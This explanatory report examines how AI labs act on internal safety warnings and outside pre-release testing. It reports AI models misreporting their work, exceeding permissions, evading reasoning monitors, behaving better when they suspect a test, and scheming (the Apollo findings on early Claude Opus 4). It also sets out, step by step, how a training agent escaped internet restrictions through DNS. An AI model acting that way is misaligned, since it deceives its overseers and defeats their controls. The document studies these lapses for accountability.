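A framework describes what a company intends to do, but not whether staff ran the tests properly, whether the advisers saw the worst results, or whether a manager had promised a launch date before the review began.

Some of the evidence comes from the labs' own admissions. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates. Staff had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to do its best, such as keeping the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a dangerous model can look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It also lengthened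 the interval between tests to six months, on the grounds that hurried tests are worse. That reason is plausible, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the original deadline was badly designed or merely inconvenient.

Anthropic has since added more ways to catch lapses. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose who receives the report, though a board member must be among the recipients if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading. About once a year an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

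A company can follow its procedure and still decide badly if the tests are poor. Kumari describes a paper from November 2026 in which Anthropic criticised tests that ask a model single questions and count how often it refuses. A model may refuse at first and give in after several harmless-looking follow-ups. A model that refuses every question about suicide will score well, although a suicidal person may need a sympathetic answer and directions to help. Everyone from the tester to the board would be relying on the same misleading score.

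Staff may also stop raising concerns. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until the company dismissed them, and Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another council, they said they feared that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up or to work closely with outside experts. They argued that being able to do both without fear is a safety mechanism. They are a party to the dispute and acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. But the committee and the advisory group depend on staff like them for information, and may recommend approving a release because nobody told them about a problem.

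Courts may settle how well some of these procedures worked in practice. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reported. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can cite its framework in its defense, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over the emails and minutes behind a decision, which none of the frameworks requires it to publish.

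## When have internal safety warnings changed a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back or restricted models because of what their own staff found in testing. OpenAI has also rushed testing of one model and released another that some of its testers had doubts about. The clearest examples of restraint came in the summer and autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of the labs' test environments.

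### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It had designed the model to handle harder tasks in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, with less help from people. Internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the work it had permission to do without asking first. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

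In GPT-6.1, these faults came with a reduction in what OpenAI calls model laziness, the habit of stopping before a task is finished. Suppose an agent is asked to repair a program but has no permission to open one of the files. A lazy agent stops there, while a persistent one may look for another way in, such as using a password it has found, without anyone's approval. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

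Few other cases show so clearly that advice changed a decision. OpenAI had chosen a launch month, its safety staff found specific faults, and the company changed its plan. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributed the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. Under the company's procedure, the final decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. But all public accounts of the tests come from OpenAI, largely from what Jain told The Wall Street Journal. The company held back only the larger model in the series and sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, whose prices it mentions in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

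GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, less than two months later. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's summary of the tests. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, on most alignment tests, particularly those that involve working as an agent. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An agent with this fault might hand over a spreadsheet that looks finished without mentioning that it could not open one of the source files. This fault is close to one of the two for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1.

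OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argued that equal scores therefore indicate a decline, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. In response to these risks, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened the containment of models in training, and planned to limit the version with the fewest restrictions on hacking tasks to a small approved group.

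So OpenAI withheld a model that behaved worse than the one on sale, and released one that behaved about as well. This standard is weak because it depends on how well the earlier model behaved. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handled dangerous requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those two models. Both findings can be true, since a model may be better at refusing to help criminals and worse at staying within its instructions.

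### Pauses in training

A lab can also act on a warning by stopping training before the model is finished. OpenAI did this twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Anthropic did it once.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes OpenAI's first slowdown. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It put its largest planned run on hold for longer while staff trained smaller models and looked for evidence that those models behaved as intended. On August 7, it also concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Closer monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI told staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that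 the alert was false.

That rule failed its first known test on September 20. OpenAI was training an agent to find information using a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. The task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the sequence of events from OpenAI's report.

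1. The search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent wrote code to query other search engines. Those requests failed.

2. The agent guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public set of test questions. It downloaded the set and its marking program from the stored web and looked for the answer there, without success.

3. It tried to contact a public chatbot, and the network blocked the request.

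4. It then found a gap in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses (DNS), which could still reach the internet. Through a public service, it used this system to pass questions to an outside chatbot.

5. The first attempts failed. The agent lengthened its waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds and received the reply "The capital of France is Paris". It then sent 18 more questions by the same route, 14 of them containing clues from the task.

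OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the monitoring system did raise an alert after about 15 minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI later described a service called Control Room that would deal with this kind of delay.

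OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. It also abandoned the model involved, which was not GPT-6.1. The training had correctly penalised this behaviour, so it is worrying that the agent still broke the rule.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, they did not find an easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1 with no internet access. It published this account on October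 23.

Anthropic's pause also became public late. Nolan (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026) reported on September 2 that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had disclosed in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. On August 14, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast with OpenAI "a bit of a script flip". The August statement is compatible with the pause, because a company can pause when its own analysis does not require it to, but anyone who read only that statement would have had the wrong idea of what Anthropic was doing that summer.

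All three pauses followed incidents. OpenAI's executives disregarded the two employees who emailed them about poor monitoring, and the company acted only after the July break-in.

### Safety, business and politics

Several people have wondered how much the labs' caution in 2026 had to do with safety, and there is some independent support for the safety explanation. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader change in how the labs thought about building larger models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, as saying that researchers were worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought". Shipper was passing on what others had said, so this is only modest evidence.

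OpenAI also had political reasons to look careful. It announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 one day before both its developer conference and a meeting between AI executives and President Trump in Washington. Altman and Amodei had called for slower development earlier that month, and releasing a model with known faults would have undercut that message. OpenAI was also reviewing what its models had done in testing, and had warned that it might find more incidents. One experimental model had got into an Australian health database.

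In August both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a financial reason to avoid a scandal but also to release a strong new product. Axios noted that their different approaches to safety might put their releases on different timetables. By November OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It launched GPT-6.2 a few days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, as Mint noted in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

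These dates are easy to overinterpret, because there is nearly always a conference, a funding round or a political meeting near any decision OpenAI makes. The delay also gave its rivals almost two months to win customers. A better commercial explanation is that GPT-6.1 was a flawed product, since businesses do not want to pay for an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work. The safety staff and the sales staff therefore had reason to want the same thing, so the delay is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if they disagreed. Customers would hardly notice a model evading monitors, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with that fault.

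An earlier delay is ambiguous in the same way. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights (its internal numbers) OpenAI planned to let anyone download. He said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because it could not take the weights back after releasing them. Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν*, which names the wrong model in its headline, also quotes Aidan Clark, who led the work, as saying OpenAI wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis". In the same week the Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI published its own open model in early August, only about a month late.

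### Releases with restrictions

Sometimes a warning changes the terms of a release but not its date. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stronger protections that its policy then called AI Safety Level 3. Its staff had tested whether the model could help people without special training plan how to get a biological weapon. People who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it was acting as a precaution because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the company's danger threshold.

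The protections included software that checks conversations as they happen and blocks those about making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also included more than a hundred security measures, many of them against theft of the model's weights. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The framework worked as its writers intended, since a worrying test result led directly to costly safeguards. But Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet about a week before the launch. The standard that the company met no longer covered certain sophisticated insiders, including some employees with broad access to the systems that handle the weights.

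Anthropic restricted Mythos much more heavily in the spring of 2026. Staff found that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company did not offer it to the public. It gave access to the technology and finance companies and other organisations described earlier, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. That supports its claim that it can be cautious without a binding rule, but it also means no rule would have prevented a release.

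Anthropic itself announced the Mythos decision, and a company benefits from saying publicly that its model is too powerful to sell freely. Still, the restriction gave defenders time to act and postponed income from other customers. It did not last long, as customers had a successor, Mythos 5, by June.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date that company leaders had set. The release was the first big test of OpenAI's new safety framework. One employee told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process" and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

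OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said they had completed all the tests, but in too little time, and that the company was rethinking its approach. In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results. Its sources said a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. In its August 2024 system card, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as medium, which its framework permitted.

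The two accounts of the result conflict, but even OpenAI's own team agreed that a week was too short for the tests. GPT-4o did not cause any of the catastrophes it was tested for, and the first result may have been right. But a bad result would have reached the leadership a few days before a public event, when it would have been hardest to act on.

### The update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out another update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the fullest published account of how a lab weighs conflicting signals.

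Updates of this kind use reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each with its own weight. This one added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer wins. If users' reactions make up 30% of the total, the scores become:

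honest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Training would now push the model towards flattery, although the main signal still favours honesty.

Before the launch, OpenAI had evidence of several kinds.

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.
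- Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named flattery as the problem.
- There was no test for flattery among the launch checks, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model.

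OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It launched the model because users who had tried it responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The problem was obvious by the Sunday after the launch. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had gone wrong by teaching the model to please users, and the A/B test largely measured whether users were pleased. OpenAI still treated the favourable result as evidence against the testers. The testers had less data, but their judgment was independent of the training signal. Labs can learn from this case by giving more weight to warnings from people whose judgments are not part of the measure that the model is trained to maximise.

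The testers were experts in how models behave and did not necessarily work on safety, but OpenAI still changed its safety review as a result. It said it would treat deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. Seventeen months later, it withheld GPT-6.1 because the model was deceptive and exceeded its authority. The earlier mistake may well have made that decision easier, but outsiders can't tell how much.

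### A late report from Google

The best-known dispute at Google was about what the company told outsiders. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and did not publish one until weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments on AI safety, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

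Both sides may be right, since a company can test a model properly and still publish the results late. The letter is not evidence that Google overruled its safety staff. But outsiders cannot use a report published after the release to object beforehand, and the delay makes it harder to know whether anyone inside the company objected.

### What departing staff said

Many safety researchers have left the labs in protest or out of worry, but few have described a specific release on which managers overruled them.

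Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF, led OpenAI's work on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, in the same week as the GPT-4o launch and shortly after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had worked on the same problem, left the company. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in CoinGeek's *OpenAI insiders accuse the company of prioritizing profits over safety*). Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Leike did not say that OpenAI should have withheld GPT-4o.

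A few weeks later, a group of current and former employees accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first. A spokeswoman said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". Platformer wrote in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that most employees seemed content and that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024. He wrote in his essay *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready, and that he did not think the company's leaders would find this controversial. He left mainly because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and OpenAI said it supported his decision. By his own account, he thought he could do more good outside the company,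 though people often list him among those who resigned in protest.

The researchers who left in September 2026 were more alarmed. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, believing there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team to join the evaluator METR, and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. "I think we need more time," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He had enjoyed his job, but he worried that AI systems might soon help build more capable successors before anyone knew how to keep them aligned. His former colleague Bilal Chughtai also resigned, and asked companies to slow down, be more open and coordinate with one another, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026).

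Engels and Chughtai objected to the speed of the whole industry, which no safety team can change by blocking one model. Amodei and Altman partly agreed with them and called for slower development that month. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, was closer to the release process than the others, but he too criticised the industry's general lack of care.

A former DeepMind researcher who writes as turntrout has described how the company handled an internal objection to a contract with the US military, not to a model's release. According to Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, the researcher wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight measures, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied.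 A few weeks later Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that reportedly had even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. The researcher learned of it from a group chat.

turntrout, in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, wrote that the company had gone back on the promise it was founded on, because it let the military buy its AI with no ban on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The longer version of *Why I left Google DeepMind* recalls months of asking senior and respected people to act, nearly all of whom declined. This is one person's account of private exchanges, and Google's policy staff may have had reasons they did not share. On the scale of involvement set out earlier, though, the proposal reached only the level of being heard.

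### Dismissals and disbanded teams

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, and the company and the researchers disagree about why. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the three had raised concerns about new model designs that might be more capable but harder to understand or control. Today's models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of misbehaviour. By August, Balesni and others had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and had complained that METR would not get enough access.

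On September 1 the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". The company began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

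OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its full statement is in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job, and that the only reason OpenAI gave him for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the company had cited her repeated access to an executive's email, which she called a mistake she had reported at once. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself had not been a problem.

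Without the evidence from the investigation, outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect its designs, and staff can break a rule and still be right about a danger. In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, though he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI says it agrees with the three safety researchers it fired that preserving people's ability to monitor models requires a commitment from the whole industry. A few weeks later, OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some of this monitoring, and it released the model.

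Labs have also broken up or moved whole teams. OpenAI disbanded Leike's team after he left in 2024 and Brundage's when he left that October, though it denies disbanding its preparedness team. Google is moving a 90-person responsible AI team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Critics fear that this will weaken the team's access to models, its independence and its ability to spot threats, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Members of a disbanded team often continue the same work elsewhere in the company, but the company loses a manager whose job was to argue for that work and a group that could object together.

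### How cases become public

The way a case becomes public depends heavily on how it ended.

| Case | What the company did | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Released it after about a week of tests for catastrophic risks | Employees spoke to reporters two months later |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Released it, then withdrew it | Users noticed, and OpenAI explained |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Released it with stronger safeguards | Anthropic announced it |
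| Mythos, spring 2026 | Restricted access | Anthropic announced it |
| Emails about poor monitoring, before July 2026 | Disregarded them | Reporters revealed them after the models had escaped |
| Training pauses, summer and autumn 2026 | Stopped some training for between 11 days and several weeks | The companies announced them, sometimes weeks later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Withheld it | The Wall Street Journal reported it first, with an OpenAI interview, and OpenAI confirmed it |

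In every case of restraint, the company was willing to talk about what it had done. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the delay of GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's head of safety systems spoke to the paper on the record. The public learned of the other cases through employees, reporters or a failure that users could see. OpenAI deserves credit for its candid account of the flattering update, but millions of people had already been able to try the update by then. If the testers had been overruled about a fault that users could not see, the company would have had much less reason to write about it.

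This makes it impossible to work out how often the labs act on safety warnings. Suppose safety staff at a lab report 100 problems in a year. Engineers fix 90, managers overrule the staff on nine, and one leads the company to delay a model. If the company announces the delay and one overruled employee talks to a reporter, the public hears of one case of each kind. It would hear the same if managers had overruled the staff on 90 and engineers had fixed nine.

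Routine fixes are probably the largest group of changes prompted by internal warnings, and they seldom get more than a line in a system card. While preparing GPT-6.2, for instance, OpenAI found that its new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and before release it adjusted which requests they refuse. thezvi called the problem "partly mitigated".

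## Which outsiders test a model before release, and on what terms?

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly let outside organisations test their models before release. But the testers often have only a few days, the lab decides what they may see, and a private tester cannot stop a launch.

### Who are the testers?

The labs' accounts of outside testing repeatedly name the same few organisations. METR is best known for measuring how long a task a model can complete without help. SecureBio, a nonprofit, measures what models know and can do in biology, including skills that might help someone make a weapon. Apollo Research looks for signs of scheming. OpenAI listed tests by METR and SecureBio among its outside assessments of GPT-5, released in 2025. Those assessments also covered hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work. SecureBio has since published its own reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6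 Sol.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 names Apollo. *SecureBio*, an unofficial digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, credits the organization SecureBio with helping to write several of the biology tests, a smaller role than running them and interpreting the results.

The British government's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models. In August 2024 the American centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Both bodies belong to a group of ten such institutes, which dropped the word "safety" from its title and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network now concentrates on the science of evaluation, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

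Governments buy some of their expertise from the same private testers. SecureBio (2026) announced that it develops biological tests for the American centre and, since February 2026, for the European Commission's AI Office. Government testers also need permission to access models. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on giving American models to the British institute, which could then test them early, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

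### From agreement to report

A test begins with an agreement about what the tester will examine, who pays and what stays secret. The industry has no common rules for these agreements, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Several evaluators have therefore adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent test. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wrote the standard, which includes a checklist on test conditions and conflicts of interest.

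SecureBio follows AEF-1 and has added its own rules. It asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money from others, but it never accepts payment that depends on the result. Companies may not train their models on its questions.

SecureBio asks for access to a version of the model as close as possible to the one that will go on sale, and to another without safety training or filters. The second version matters because users sometimes find ways around the safeguards, and because testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. In one round of tests, SecureBio found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets. If a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly, its raw score is 30%, but its score on the questions it answered is 75%. Neither figure is quite right as a measure of what the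 model knows, since the refused questions may have been harder.

SecureBio tested two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the likely launch version and one without safeguards. The likely launch version beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of four knowledge tests, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The copy without safeguards set a record on a test of whether an AI agent can get dangerous orders past the companies that make DNA. It found a method that works against some screening systems but would be inconvenient to carry out. SecureBio might have missed this if it had tested only the launch version.

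Testers also have to prevent models from being trained on their tasks. SecureBio keeps some tasks secret from everyone and compares the model's scores on those with its scores on the rest, because a large gap would suggest that the model had seen the other tasks in training. It gives labs only summary scores, so that they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks.

Finally, the tester writes a report. SecureBio publishes its report alongside the lab's system card, to stop the lab from quoting its findings out of context. The lab reads the report first and may point out confidential business information, but it may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. System cards are often much vaguer about how the testers reached their results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now". Several developers share much more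 detail privately with bodies such as the national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which is that the lab should have time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The rule makes less sense for a finding about a model's honesty, because a dishonest model can mislead users without an attacker. If the lab releases the model during the waiting period, customers will use it before they can read the warning.

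### Four days with Astra

Before it released Astra, OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then received only four business days (six days counting the weekend). According to NPR, SecureBio said in its disclosure that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days under AEF-1.

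Such short timelines may be fairly typical. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. He expects the problem to get worse. Kasten was giving a general impression and SecureBio documented a single case, so we can't infer the average from either. But SecureBio's four days were for a model that OpenAI had rated Critical for hacking, and one would expect the company to allow more time for outside tests of every kind on such a model.

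Four days is enough for some tests, since a computer can put several hundred questions to a model and mark the answers in a few hours. Other work depends on people, who have to read what an agent did over a long task, decide whether a strange result was a fault in the test, and write new tests for unexpected abilities. Trials with untrained people, like Anthropic's for Opus 4, need recruits, as well as experts to grade the recruits' plans. If the lab fixes a fault, somebody should test the model again, because the fix may have failed or caused a different problem.

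Rare failures are hard to find in any short test. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. A tester who runs 500 tasks has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never seeing it. Getting that chance down to 5% takes about 3,000 tasks, and somebody has to check each result. If a million customers each gave the model one task a day, they would encounter the failure about 1,000 times daily.

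Outsiders had similar trouble after the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate, at first for two days and later for six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this account comes mostly from the investigators' own words.

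Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, thinks evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who refuses a four-day test cannot test the model at all, and the public learns less. The argument for refusing is that a hurried test can make a launch look more carefully checked than it was. SecureBio accepted the terms and published them, so readers can give the result less weight. That seems better than refusing or keeping quiet, although it works only if people read the disclosure.

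### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo, an outside tester, advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, either inside the company or outside, because it schemed and deceived so often, according to Anthropic's system card. Apollo's tests typically instruct a model to pursue some goal at all costs and then put it in a situation where deceiving people would help. Apollo saw the model try to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

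Anthropic attributed the results mostly to a known fault that it had not yet trained out. The early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. After further training, the company ran similar tests of its own on the final model, found much less worrying behaviour and released it.

Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about, and it chose to publish the warning. This is strong evidence that outside advice can reach the public record, but weaker evidence that the advice changed the decision, because Anthropic was working on the fault anyway and might have released the same model on the same day without Apollo. Anthropic itself also judged the warning out of date, based on its own tests. The British institute, UK AISI, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses. When a lab keeps training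 a model after outsiders have finished testing it, their evaluation describes a version that will not be released.

The public outside reports from 2026 mostly describe risks without advising for or against a launch. SecureBio, for instance, wrote that it expected its analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol to help OpenAI reduce the risk of biological misuse. The British institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more prone to unauthorised attacks in simulations, but OpenAI kept the model on sale. METR's November assessment of Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which concerns the whole company more than any single release. According to NPR, a recent report on that subject, apparently METR's, made people in the field worry about how close the labs are to AI that builds its own successors.

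### When the model suspects a test

More time for testing would not solve every problem, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested and may behave better when they do. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

The effect on a test result is easy to calculate if we assume that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test:

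measured rate of misbehaviour = real rate × share of tests it does not suspect

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, which it does in 60% of tests. Testers will see it misbehave in 4% of trials. If its successor misbehaves in 15% of real tasks but suspects 90% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in 1.5% of trials. Outside evaluators would report an improvement even though the newer model is worse. The distortion is probably smaller in practice, because real models don't always behave perfectly when they are suspicious, and some may not change their behaviour at all. But outsiders who see only test results cannot tell how large it is.

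Evaluators disagree about how much tests still reveal. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results get less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, which have more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research agreed that it is very difficult to predict from a test how a model will behave elsewhere. But he thinks there is strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal beyond the task.

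Testers can get round part of the problem with better access. They can look for misbehaviour in records of real work, compare copies of the model saved during training, or read its raw reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test. Labs would not normally send this material to an outside organisation, so evaluators have asked to work inside the labs.

### Evaluators inside the lab

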